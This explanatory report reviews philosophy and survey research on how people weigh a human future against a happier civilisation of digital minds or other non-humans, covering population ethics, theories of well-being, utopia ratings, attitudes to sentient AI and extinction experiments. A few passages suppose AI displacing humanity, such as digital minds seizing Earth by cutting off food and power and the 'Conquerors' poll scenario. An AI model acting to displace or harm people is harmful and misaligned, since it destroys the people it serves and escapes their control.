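# How people value happy civilisations unlike humanity when choosing long-term futures

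## The choice between humanlike futures and happy but unfamiliar ones

Psychologists and philosophers study how people value a far future that belongs to beings who live very well but differ greatly from present-day humans. Such an unfamiliar civilisation might consist of digital minds, aliens or heavily altered human descendants. The subject draws on moral psychology and population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes that differ in which people exist or how many.

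Suppose someone can choose which of two futures comes about. In the human future, ten billion modestly happy people live on Earth at any one time for the next million years. They fall in love, get ill, quarrel about politics and bury their parents, and most of them are glad on balance to have lived. In the digital future, ten billion digital minds live on Earth for the same million years, each far happier than any human has ever been. They have no families, make no music and take no interest in the planet's history. No humans live in this future. Which future should the person choose?

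Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, define a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience. The definition covers simulated brains as well as AI systems, but not a machine that only behaves as if it felt something. The opening case also assumes that the experiences of these minds can go well or badly, and that they go very well. Nobody knows whether these assumptions would hold. Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in early 2025. The median expert put the chance that digital minds are possible in principle at 90%, and the chance that someone will have created one by 2100 at 65%. The experts disagreed about whether such minds would fare well, though they leaned slightly towards yes. Some expected builders to design for well-being, while others expected neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that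 the sample probably over-represented people who already thought digital minds likely or important.

A person who turns down the digital future because they think computers cannot feel, or that owners would abuse the digital minds, has rejected the stipulation that those minds are happy. Their answer therefore doesn't yet show how they value happy digital minds.

### Better, preferred, permissible

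"Which should they pick?" combines three questions: which future is better, which one a person prefers, and which actions are permissible. Someone might say that the digital future is better, meaning that it contains more of whatever makes a world good, but still prefer the human future, much as a parent can hope that their own child wins a prize another child deserves more. They might also think it wrong to bring the digital future about if that meant killing anyone. These answers are compatible because they address different questions.

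Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) note in *Population ethical intuitions* that people may consider one world better than another without thinking it required, or even permitted, to bring that world about. They give the example of the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a man to his death would stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Someone can refuse to push and still agree that one death is a better outcome than five. An arrangement may also be permissible without being the best. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that humans might defensibly keep their property and some social privileges in a world full of digital minds, as a practical compromise, whether or not fundamental moral theory would rank that arrangement first.

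It is easy to confuse whether someone would prefer humanity to survive with whether they think it should. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, quotes an interview in which the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he "would prefer the human race to endure". Thiel hesitated, and said that the question had many others implicit in it. Douthat then asked whether the human race should survive, and Thiel said yes. He was answering a different question from the one he had hesitated over, and his answer leaves open what he counts as the human race, since he went on to say that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

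Researchers also switch between asking which world is better and asking which one people prefer. In one study by Caviola and colleagues, participants rated how much better or worse a world would be with one more person in it. In another, participants read about two happy civilisations of different sizes and said which they would prefer if only one could exist. The switch does little harm there because the participants had no tie to either civilisation, so their preferences are a fair guide to what they thought better. Preferences would be a much poorer guide if one of the civilisations were their own, because attachment could lead people to prefer it even if they thought the other was better.

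### What varies from case to case

The opening case describes how happy the digital minds are, roughly how unlike us they are, and how almost nothing of human culture survives among them, but it leaves out how they came to have the future to themselves. They might descend from humans who were gradually altered or whose brains were copied into computers. They might have arrived long after an unrelated disaster wiped humans out. Or they might have displaced humans, which means killing them, driving them out or depriving them of control. Displacement is one form of replacement, the wider term for any change in which other beings come to exist instead of humans. Replacement could also happen without any killing, if people freely had fewer and fewer children while machines multiplied.

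A civilisation descended from humans may not resemble them. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* cites a 2017 blog post in which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants. The article argues that uploaded minds would have no bodies and only porous boundaries between individuals, and would differ so much from biological people that they would form a new species. Such minds would have human ancestors but perhaps little else in common with us. Aliens could share no ancestry with us and still have families, jokes and funerals.

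Descent from humans seems to matter a great deal to some people. The journalist Sigal Samuel describes "AI successionists" as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir, even if humans go extinct. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that many who welcome a posthuman future reject that view, because they want the posthumans to be transformed versions of human beings. The distinction is real, although this is a polemicist's account of what opponents believe and no survey supports it.

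Likeness to humanity also has several parts. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* discusses features that would make AIs more acceptable as successors, including consciousness, division into distinct individuals, and art, science, philosophy and curiosity. On most views a being without consciousness cannot be happy, so a civilisation that lacked it would not be an example of a happy but unfamiliar one. The other features could vary while the happiness stayed fixed.

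Changing the alternative can reverse a person's answer. Suppose a natural virus kills every human in the year 3000, and ten thousand years later the same blissful minds, built by a distant species, settle the empty Earth. Someone who earlier chose the human future over these minds may well be glad they came, since the alternative is now a dead planet.

In another version of the story, there is no virus, and the minds take the Earth by cutting off food and power to ten billion people. They are just as happy as in the virus story. The obvious objection is to the killing, and it would apply to a conquering human army too. A study that uses only this version therefore cannot separate a dislike of unfamiliar beings from a dislike of murder. Bernard Williams describes a related case, in which benevolent aliens conclude that the world would go better without humans.

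In a variant that preserves more of humanity, the digital minds began as copies of volunteers' brains, and they still speak Portuguese and Hindi, sing old songs and know who their great-grandparents were. Someone who cares about culture and memory might now choose the digital future, while someone who cares about human bodies would still choose the human one. A variant can also change how happy either civilisation is. In an experiment on extinction, Stefan Schubert and colleagues told some participants that if humanity survived, its future would be far better than the present.

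The choice changes more if the unfamiliar beings live alongside humans, because neither group may have to give up much. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the resources of a technologically advanced future: all to humans, all to digital minds that turn resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency, or 99.99% to the digital minds and 0.01% to humans. For someone who wants the largest total of well-being, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom guess, without survey evidence, that from an ordinary human point of view it might be more than 90% as desirable as humans keeping everything, since the wealth available would exceed today's by many orders of magnitude. They think the hard part is preventing either side from later overriding the other's interests. Still, a question that offers only the two extremes forces people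 to make a trade-off that they might not face in reality.

### What "happy" means

The discussion so far has not explained what the digital minds' happiness consists in. In ordinary speech, "happiness" often means a passing mood of contentment. Philosophers usually ask about well-being, which is whatever is ultimately good for an individual. Pummer, in *Adding Happy People*, counts a life as happy if it is on balance well worth living from the point of view of the person living it. That definition leaves open what makes a life worth living, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out the three standard kinds of answer.

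Hedonism holds that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain, which makes it fairly easy to see how digital minds could have better lives than ours. Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution limited human pleasure. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas no single meal improves them nearly as much, so natural selection would have favoured pain that is more intense than enjoyment. Boredom and tolerance then weaken the pleasures we do have. An engineer could remove these limits and build a mind whose pleasures were as intense as the worst torture is painful. Even if that mind did nothing but feel pleasure for a million years, its life would be superb according to hedonism.

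According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. On this view, the happy digital mind may look even stranger. One of Shulman and Bostrom's examples is a mind designed to want there to be at least fourteen stars. The universe already satisfies that desire, so on the simplest version of the theory the mind's life is going very well. Many philosophers would add conditions, such as that the desire be reasonable or that the mind endorse having it. Human desires raise the same long-standing problem. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who, fully informed of her options, wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is then the best life for her, and others find this absurd.

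According to objective list theories, several things are good for a person, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, and they do not all reduce to pleasure or satisfied desire. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could excel by this standard too, with deeper friendships, longer projects and a spotless moral record. But the digital minds in the opening case have no families, no music and no curiosity about the past. If love, beauty and knowledge are on the list, it is doubtful that these minds are flourishing, even if their days are pleasant. Changing the case to give them friends, art and learning would also make them much more familiar.

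When people reject a happy but unfamiliar civilisation, their reasons can be hard to interpret. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give a person any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they lay plugged in and wrote nothing. Someone who would not plug in, because they want to do things and not only to feel as if they had, will probably be unimpressed by a civilisation of pure pleasure, whether or not its members are human. A researcher can mistake this disagreement about well-being for prejudice against digital minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most philosophers look for one account of well-being that fits every being whose life can go well or badly, perhaps including AI, but some think that humans and non-humans need different accounts. If they do, a human list of goods might be the wrong way to judge an alien's life.

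### Whether adding happy lives makes the world better

Almost no one who would live in either future exists yet, so the choice also depends on whether creating happy beings is good in itself. One view holds that it is, because happy lives are good and, as *Population Ethics* puts it, more of a good thing makes an outcome better, other things being equal. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls the opposing view the intuition of neutrality. On this view, a new person may be good or bad for others, but her own well-being, within a wide range, makes the world neither better nor worse. Jan Narveson's slogan for it is that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people".

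Broome finds the intuition attractive but argues against it. He imagines a world of four people and compares two ways of adding the same fifth person, one with a good life and the other with a somewhat less good life. If neutral means equally good, both enlarged worlds are exactly as good as the original, and therefore as good as each other. But one is better, because the fifth person is better off in it and nobody else is affected. Broome also considers a looser sense of neutrality, and he ends by rejecting the intuition as a claim about goodness. He allows that it may still hold as a claim about what people ought to do.

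On average, lay people are not neutral about adding a happy person to the world. Caviola and colleagues asked 157 Americans to imagine adding one person living in bliss to a world of one million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that the new world was equally good, the average answer was 5.06. In a follow-up study, the average was 5.64 when the original world was empty and 4.74 when it already held ten billion people. Both studies asked which world is better, so they do not test the version of neutrality that Broome does not reject. They also described the extra person only as "a person", so the answers may not apply to a digital mind or an alien.

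Neutrality about creating happy beings supports the human future less than one might expect. If the happiness of digital minds who do not yet exist is no reason to create them, the happiness of humans born half a million years from now is no reason to create those humans either. That leaves the interests of people alive today, who would have a strong complaint against being displaced but a much weaker one against successors who arrive long after their deaths. Neutrality also does not settle how to treat digital minds once they exist. As Shulman and Bostrom observe, the doubts about creating happy beings no longer apply at that point, and the digital minds have interests of their own to weigh against ours.

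## Surveys of ideal societies and of attitudes to digital minds

A preference about the far future concerns a whole way of life, which is much harder to describe in a questionnaire than the addition of one happy person. Researchers have studied such preferences in two ways. Some ask people to describe or rate an ideal society, and the answers show how far people's ordinary hopes already depart from familiar life. Others ask whether anyone should build machines that can feel, and how humans ought to treat them. Respondents in these studies do not choose between a blissful digital civilisation and a modestly happy human one, so their answers are only indirect evidence about that choice.

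### What people put in an ideal society

Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2022), in *Profiles of an Ideal Society*, compared the ideal societies of people in Australia, China, the UK and the US. Most participants favoured one of four visions, which the researchers call Modern Green, Primitivist, Futurist and Religious. In a modern green utopia, people use clean technology to live within ecological limits, whereas in a primitivist one they live more simply. The popularity of each vision differed between countries, but people in all four drew on much the same ideas.

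The Futurist vision comes closest to an unfamiliar civilisation. *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) reports that people with this profile were more likely to endorse the statement "People are completely transformed by advances in science and technology", and that they put little weight on everyone being good and honest. The profile was more common in China and Australia than in the UK and the US. So a recognisable group of people want a society in which humans have changed a great deal, but it is hard to say how much. "Completely transformed" might mean better medicine and a lifespan of two hundred years, or it might mean having no body. The statement is also only about people, and someone could want humanity transformed without caring about aliens or machines that live equally well.

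Respondents in that study had their own ideals in mind, whereas Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues (2020), in the earlier *Greens or Space Invaders*, gave people a vision to react to. They recruited 124 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Some read about an ecologically friendly city with clean energy, plenty of plants and animals, and just enough for everyone to avoid poverty. Others read about a technologically advanced city with immense energy supplies, general wealth, and robots that "fulfil almost every possible human need and desire". A third group described an ordinary day in their own lives. Everyone who read about a city imagined living there, wrote a few sentences about it, and rated it on a scale from 1 to 7.

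On average, people gave the green city 5.02 and the high-tech city 4.50. Both scores are above the midpoint. With so few participants, the gap between them could easily be due to chance, but in a second experiment with 288 people, the green city scored significantly higher.

Neither text mentions whether the inhabitants are friendly, honest or calm, but participants in the first experiment rated the life they had imagined on all of these qualities. They pictured the green city as warmer, more peaceful and fairer, with more happiness and less stress, and these differences remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each person liked the society overall. They pictured life in the high-tech city as less warm than the control group's ordinary day.

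If a mention of robots is enough to make a city of humans seem cold, readers of the opening case may well imagine the digital minds as cold too, even if told that those minds are blissful. This is a guess, since Fernando and colleagues described only human inhabitants, but it matters because perceived warmth seems to increase support. They cite Bain and colleagues, who found that people were more willing to support a possible future society if they expected its members to be warm and moral.

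A weakness of this comparison is that the two cities differ in robots, wildlife and wealth all at once, so a participant who rated the high-tech city lower may have disliked the machines or may have found the consumption vulgar. Fernando and colleagues stress the contrast between having plenty and having enough. They draw on a study across several countries by Hornsey and colleagues, who asked people for their ideal levels of good things such as health, freedom and happiness. The answers clustered around 70–80% of the maximum, and relatively few people wanted as much as possible.

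This result gives some reason to doubt that people would prefer the digital future on happiness alone. A hedonist will count all of the digital minds' extra happiness as an advantage, but someone who wouldn't choose maximum happiness for themselves may see little gain, or even a loss, as happiness nears the maximum. Still, people might stop at 75% because they can't imagine the top of the scale or suspect a catch, and neither reason implies that they think less happiness is better.

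The experiments also measured whether liking a society makes people want to act. Participants who liked the green city more were more eager to change society and more likely to give part of a one-dollar bonus to the Sierra Club, an environmental charity. Liking the high-tech city predicted neither. This does not show that people care less about high-tech futures. In the second experiment, participants thought ordinary people could do less to bring about the high-tech city, and other research suggests that most people expect technology to advance whatever they do. Also, none of the four charities on offer promoted new technology in general.

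### Whole utopias and single improvements

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, the writer Holden Karnofsky reports a rougher survey covering a wider range of societies. He collected visions of utopia from existing writing, added some of his own, and had several hundred people rate them online. None averaged as high as 4 on a five-point scale. The highest-rated was a society built on freedom, where people can do whatever they want so long as they don't interfere with anyone else's life. Technology has made everything affordable, and everyone is happy, with strong friendships and enjoyable days. Karnofsky hadn't expected this one to win, because his respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left. The utopia he had written around government did terribly.

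Single properties fared much better. Karnofsky's *Visualizing Utopia* reports that "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" each scored 4.5 or higher.

Part of the difference may arise because objections accumulate across features. If a utopia has ten features, each of which puts off one reader in ten, and the dislikes are independent, the chance that a reader is happy with all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Nearly two thirds of readers will then object to something, even though nine in ten approve of each feature. The digital future in the opening case has no families, no music, no interest in history and no humans, which gives a reader at least four chances to object. It could score badly for this reason alone, even if no one had a special attachment to humanity. The popular properties also each remove an evil and leave the rest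 of life unchanged, whereas a description of a full utopia has to cover how people spend their days.

Karnofsky's explanation is that detailed utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they contain so little conflict. People get satisfaction from overcoming difficulties, and they form friendships by suffering together and joking, often at someone's expense. A world without trouble seems to leave less room for this.

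Descriptions of ideal societies are homogeneous because it is hard to describe many kinds of life at once. A specific description has to include particular activities, and any particular way of living appeals to only a small part of the population. Karnofsky's example is *Walden Two*, a novel about a planned community whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on music, chess, tennis and the like. He grants that nearly every sentence of the summary he read sounds like an improvement on present life, but he still pictured fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. The community starts to feel totalitarian once the reader imagines everybody living this way, and he thinks *Brave New World* gets its effect largely by exaggerating such features.

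The alien quality is related to distance from the present. People value many things about their lives that they couldn't easily list, so an imagined world always seems to be missing something. They are also used to improving things one step at a time. Karnofsky suspects that a description of today's world would have sounded like a horrible dystopia to most people a thousand years ago, though he thinks today's world is probably much better than theirs.

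He offers all this as a hypothesis, and his ratings don't test it. To do that, someone would have to make a utopia less dull while keeping it just as strange, and see whether the score rose. But the account is useful for interpreting a low rating. Dullness and uniformity would count against a human civilisation too. Only the complaint that a society is alien concerns unfamiliarity as such, and even there the trouble is distance from the present way of life, which may have little to do with species. (This is one reason to suspect status quo bias.)

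The success of the freedom-based society fits the account, because an abstract description lets readers assume that they'll keep whatever they like about their current lives. Karnofsky thinks the abstractness also makes such a society hard to picture and so not very compelling. For the same reason, the high score is little evidence of how people value unfamiliar civilisations. People free to do anything for a million years might become very strange, and the respondents were not rating that possibility.

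To show the trade-off, Karnofsky arranges possible utopias on a spectrum. At the conservative end is a world exactly like ours except that nobody gets cancer. At the radical end, everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure at all times, which he expects many readers to regard as a dystopia. In one of the two worlds in between, people live comfortably and devote themselves to art, games and science, but still compete, argue and envy one another. The other is similar but much calmer, with less jealousy, and he thinks this makes it slightly less appealing. He gives no survey scores for these worlds, so the spectrum reflects only his own judgement of what people would find off-putting.

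He finds a fifth arrangement, which combines the other four worlds, more satisfying than any of them alone. Each citizen starts in a waiting room with a door to each world, picks one, and can later return and try another. If other people share his reaction, then some of the resistance to a life of pure pleasure is resistance to having it imposed on everyone permanently, as in the opening case, where nobody can go back.

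Karnofsky also argues that people are right to be wary of a radically different world when they haven't been through the steps that lead to it. Much about modern life would horrify someone from three hundred years ago, but he thinks the same person might have been content had they lived through each change in turn. A survey that asks respondents to imagine a world a million years from now therefore measures their reaction to the sudden change as well as to the world itself. A sceptic would add that gradual change can also reconcile people to losses they ought to have resisted, so their acceptance doesn't prove that the resulting world is good.

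### When respondents reject the assumptions

A survey for a planned book by the philosopher William MacAskill shows how hard it is to get people to answer the question they are asked. The book was about longtermism, roughly the view that we should give great weight to how our actions affect the far future. In the survey, 403 college-educated Americans read two short arguments. The first was that future generations matter as much as the present one. The second was that a larger population is better if everything else is equal, and that humanity must eventually spread beyond the solar system. Respondents then answered questions on seven-point scales.

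They were mildly in favour of settling other solar systems, with an average of 4.71. Of the 75 who were strongly in favour, 35 gave reasons to do with wonder, discovery or unlocking potential, and 28 said that humanity needed it to survive. Only one mentioned that more people would exist. Among the 24 who were strongly against, the most common reason was that it would never happen, but eight said that humanity would be a disaster for other solar systems. These answers clearly show a wish for humanity to carry on, but they are little evidence of whether the same people would be pleased to see others living out there instead of humans.

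Respondents also said which of two civilisations they would prefer if only one could exist. Both would last a million years, but one would have ten billion people in every generation and the other would have one billion. Their members would be equally happy, and neither civilisation would have any trouble with resources, the environment or overpopulation. On a scale from 1 (strong preference for the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strong preference for the larger), the average was 3.56, slightly on the side of the smaller one, even though everyone had just read an argument for larger populations.

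The reasons respondents gave make this result much less clear. Of the 74 people who strongly preferred the smaller civilisation, 25 mentioned resources, 22 crowding, ten overpopulation and eight the environment. (Some people gave more than one reason.) Respondents had been asked to leave these problems out. Of the 34 who strongly preferred the larger civilisation, 23 said it was because there would be more happy people, so some respondents did answer as intended. Another 125 were indifferent. Perhaps they thought that numbers don't matter, or perhaps they thought that more people would be better but expected the extra people to cause enough trouble to cancel out the benefit. The question also describes the members as "equally happy" without quite saying that they are happy.

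These problems arose with a fairly easy stipulation, since everyone understands what it would be like to have enough food and space. It is surely harder to suppose that a computer feels joy and that nobody is mistreating it. If a survey records only the final choice, researchers won't be able to tell who refused to suppose this.

Answers about the distant future are also hard to interpret. Agreement that life for the average person would be better in a thousand years than it is today averaged 4.49. For a million years, it averaged 3.97, almost exactly neutral, and answers to many of the other million-year questions also clustered near the midpoint. The researcher suggested that people don't really have beliefs about times so remote. Answers near the midpoint may therefore reflect a lack of opinion.

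### Attitudes to building and protecting digital minds

Surveys about AI can avoid some of this remoteness, because many people expect to live alongside the machines in question. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports three waves of the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which together covered 3,500 American adults in samples balanced to match the census. The main survey ran in late 2021 and again in April and May 2023, and a supplement with different questions ran between May and July 2023. The researchers define sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering, so their "sentient AIs" correspond to the digital minds in the opening case.

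In 2021, 57.7% of respondents supported a global ban on developing sentience in AI, whereas forecasters had expected about 24%. Support was 61.5% in the main 2023 survey, a rise that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons, and 69.5% in the 2023 supplement. The supplement's other questions focused more on risks to humans, which may have made respondents more cautious, so its higher figure probably doesn't reflect a hardening of opinion within a few weeks.

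| Proposed ban | Main survey, 2023 | Supplement, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot-human hybrids | 67.8% | 72.3% |
| AI-enhanced humans | 65.8% | 71.1% |
| Sentience in AI | 61.5% | 69.5% |
| Data centres able to train smarter-than-human AI | not asked | 64.4% |
| Smarter-than-human general AI | not asked | 62.9% |

The first two rows show that respondents were at least as keen to ban enhanced humans and hybrids as to ban sentient AI, which is surprising if human ancestry makes a successor civilisation welcome. People may find a half-familiar being more disturbing than a wholly artificial one. Or respondents may have been thinking about the near future, and about who could afford the enhancements or might be forced to have them. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, and respondents were not told that the enhanced humans would be happy.

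Support for the ban on sentient AI can also be interpreted in several ways. In 2023 about three quarters of respondents agreed that AI may be harmful to future generations, and in the supplement 47.9% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. People with those fears might support a ban to prevent AIs from displacing humans. But someone could also support it for the sake of the AIs, to avoid creating beings who will probably suffer. That motive would fit with the concern many respondents expressed for such beings once they exist. In the main 2023 survey, 71.1% agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect, and 57.5% supported welfare standards to protect them.

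Support fell as the protections became stronger. Only 37.7% backed legal rights for sentient AIs, and 44.6% thought that they belonged in the "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests count. Anthis and colleagues also asked the supplement's respondents about similar statements on AIs in general, which gives a rough measure of how much the word "sentient" changes people's answers. The word added about 15 percentage points to agreement that AIs deserve respect and about 11 to support for legal rights, which was 26.8% without it. It made almost no difference to support for campaigns against exploitation.

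They also cared more about some artificial beings than about others. Asked how much moral concern they should show, on a scale from 1 to 5, respondents in 2023 gave exact digital copies of human brains 3.43, the highest score of eleven kinds of AI. Human-like companion robots got 3.34, exact digital copies of animals 3.07 and complex language algorithms 2.90. Characters in video games came last with 2.46. The ranking may reflect guesses about which of these beings have experiences, rather than concern for likeness to humans for its own sake. The question didn't say that all of them could feel, and a copied brain is an obvious candidate for a machine that can. Only 38.2% of respondents thought that AI could ever be sentient, while 23.8% thought it never could and the rest were unsure.

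The 2023 surveys took place within months of ChatGPT's release, and people have since encountered far more capable AI systems. The figures are best treated as a record of opinion at that time. Anthis and colleagues planned to repeat the main survey in later years.

### The world people expect

The main AIMS surveys also asked people to imagine a future in which sentient AIs are widespread. Pauketat and colleagues analysed the answers of 2,401 respondents from 2021 and 2023, who rated six forecasts from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). Respondents most expected humans to use sentient AIs as subjects in scientific and medical research (3.43 on average), followed by exploiting their labour (3.25). They were more doubtful that humans would treat sentient AIs cruelly (2.79) and about neutral on whether AI welfare would be an important social issue (2.94).

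These respondents expected a world in which humans are still in charge and AIs work for them, sometimes unhappily, which is far from a planet of blissful digital minds. This is partly because the questions were all about how humans would treat AIs or whether AIs would need help. Respondents had no chance to forecast that AIs would run their own affairs or succeed humanity. Even so, someone with these expectations would have to set many of them aside before the stipulated happiness in the opening case could affect their judgement. In the main 2023 survey, the median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive within five years.

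People who attributed more of a mind to existing AI systems gave higher ratings to all six forecasts, including those about cruelty and those about welfare. They may have foreseen a struggle like those over slavery or animal rights, in which some people abuse AI systems and others advocate for them. Another possible explanation is that some people give high ratings to every item, which would make almost any two answers positively correlated.

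### From a rating to a choice

The general problem is acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever statement one is shown. It is likely to be worst for subjects people have never thought about, and few people have settled views on the rights of sentient machines. In the survey for MacAskill's book, agreement that we should do more to help future generations averaged 6.03 out of 7, but agreement with accepting a tax rise of five percentage points for their benefit averaged only 4.25. People agree much more readily when no sacrifice is involved, and the AIMS respondents could see none in banning sentient AI.

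Anthis and colleagues ran one check on the effect of their wording. They copied a question by the polling company YouGov about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, which gave the arguments in favour, and found 69.1% support. Support was 65.9% when they framed the question from the critics' point of view, so the slant evidently made little difference there. But both versions asked whether people supported something, so respondents who tend to say yes could have done so to either, and the test was about a pause, not sentience. A better check would show people opposite statements, such as "humanity should ban sentient AI" and "humanity should be free to create sentient AI", and count how many agreed with both.

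Large majorities can also hold their opinions only weakly. Pauketat and colleagues found that answers on banning sentient AI, enhanced humans and hybrids averaged 4.62 across the two main surveys, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no opinion.

A direct choice between two civilisations avoids the problem of agreement, since there is no statement to agree with. It also differs from the rating that Fernando and colleagues used to measure how much people liked a city. One of their items, "This is the kind of society that I would love to live in", concerns the respondent's own life. A person might hate living in a city run by robots and still think that those who grow up there have excellent lives. In the opening case, the person choosing will be dead for nearly all of the million years, so whether they would enjoy the place is irrelevant.

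Average ratings don't show which society most people would choose. Suppose three people rate a human future and a digital future out of 5. All three give the human future a 4. Two give the digital future a 5, and the third gives it a 1. The human future has the higher average, 4 against about 3.7, but two of the three people would choose the digital one. In the experiments on green and high-tech cities, each participant saw only one city, so nobody compared them. A low score also doesn't show that people would rather keep the present world. Respondents who gave a utopia an average of 3.5 out of 5 might rate the present world even lower.

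## Experiments on human extinction and the loss of a good future

A search of the web and recent preprints found no experiment that makes people choose between human survival and a happier non-human civilisation. Such an experiment would provide the most direct evidence, and one may still exist, because the search did not cover medical databases, news reports or polls of AI researchers.

The nearest thing is an online poll that accompanied *Life 3.0*, physicist Max Tegmark's book about the long-term effects of AI. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents the first 14,866 people's answers, including which of twelve futures they preferred. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the options. In "Descendants", AIs replace humans but give them a "graceful exit", and humans see the AIs as worthy heirs, much as parents feel proud of a child who outdoes them. In "Conquerors",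 AI decides that humans are a threat or a nuisance and gets rid of them. In several others, humans and AIs live side by side.

Votes for or against "Descendants" would reveal little about how people value happy AIs. The description doesn't mention whether the AIs are happy, or whether they feel anything at all. It also includes human approval, so someone might choose the scenario because the humans in it leave contented. Anyone who would rather share the future can vote for coexistence, so the poll never forces a choice between a human future and a better one for somebody else. The poll was also open to anyone, and people interested in a book about AI were probably over-represented.

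In experiments on extinction, participants judge how bad it would be if humans died out and nobody took their place.

### Parfit's three outcomes

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, based their experiments on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit predicted that most people would see a greater difference in how bad the outcomes are between peace and the first war than between the two wars, but he believed the difference between the two wars was greater.

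The prediction makes sense if people count only those alive at the time. In a world of eight billion, a war that kills 99% kills 7.92 billion people, and a war that kills everyone kills another 80 million. Parfit's view depends on the people who would have lived later. Survivors of the smaller war could rebuild, but the larger war would leave no survivors. Schubert and colleagues quote an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the future could hold at least 10^16 human lives of normal length, which is more than a million for every person alive today. Someone who is neutral about creating happy people won't count those missing lives as a loss, and so has less reason to agree with Parfit.

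In their own version, the researchers replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% of people to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, 80% dead and everyone dead. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the gap between the first two or the last two was greater. The researchers classed participants as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the last two.

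In the main study, 1,251 British participants each read one of five versions. The control version contained only the three outcomes. A second replaced the human victims with zebras, and in a third the catastrophe sterilised 80% or 100% of people but killed no one. The "salience" version included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, since humanity could recover from the loss of 80% of people and go on to a long future. In the "utopia" version, participants read that humanity, if it survived, would enjoy a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way". Schubert and colleagues then repeated the study with 855 Americans, and two of the versions with 196 Oxford students.

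| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Long-term consequences made salient | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Survival leads to utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

*Share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.*

Parfit was right that most people disagree with him, at least until they hear more about the future. In the control version, fewer than a quarter of the British participants agreed with him. The figure rose to half when participants were briefly reminded about the long term, and to about three quarters when they were told the future would be a utopia.

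These percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in some other order, which was about a third of the Oxford students who read the control version. Including them lowers the figures but keeps the pattern, with 19% of all British participants in the control group finding extinction uniquely bad, against 67% in the utopia group. The people left out may be especially relevant to this report, because some might have thought that the planet would be better off without humans, or that it would be kinder for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to struggle on. In a preliminary study with 183 Americans, 78% said that human extinction would be bad, so about one in five did not. People who don't mind extinction may be more willing than others to leave the future to another civilisation, but Schubert and colleagues had no reason to ask them about that.

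The answers also seem easy to change. In a blog post about the study, also titled *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert concludes that lay views on extinction may be relatively unstable, partly because most people have rarely thought about it. By contrast, answers differed little between the versions among 71 people who considered reducing the risk of human extinction and similar catastrophes the most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad in the control version and 95% in the utopia version. These people had thought about the subject much more, but they had also chosen the cause, presumably because they already held something like Parfit's view.

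### What the deaths contribute

The sterilisation version is the closest to humanity being replaced without anyone being killed. Everyone alive lives out their life, and if 100% of people are sterile, humanity ends with the present generation. Removing the deaths doubled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad. In the US, the share rose by only ten percentage points, a change that was just short of statistically significant.

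This gives some support to the researchers' explanation that people answering the control version mostly think about the victims, which is a further reason to leave killing out of some questions about replacement. But even without any deaths, about half of the British participants and seven in ten of the Americans thought the step from no catastrophe to 80% sterile was the worse one. Perhaps this is because losing the ability to have children seriously harms people who want them, and a catastrophe that sterilises 80% of people has already done most of that harm.

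Participants were more likely to think that losing the last fifth of a species mattered most when the species was zebras than when it was humans. Schubert and colleagues expected this because they thought people would feel less for individual zebras and so pay more attention to the species. The result doesn't show that people care more about zebras than about humans, since each question compared two losses within the same species. But it suggests that many people see some value in a species continuing, even when they haven't been told that its members will have wonderful lives. This could make them reluctant to see humans disappear, however happy our successors would be.

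### Whose utopia?

The utopia in the experiment was human. Participants read that humanity would have no more war, crime or sadness, and that people would be much happier than they are today. They also read that if everyone died, "no humans will ever live anymore", and all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever. Extinction therefore meant losing a great deal of future happiness, future humans, and human knowledge and culture, and a person who cared about only one of these losses could still find extinction uniquely bad.

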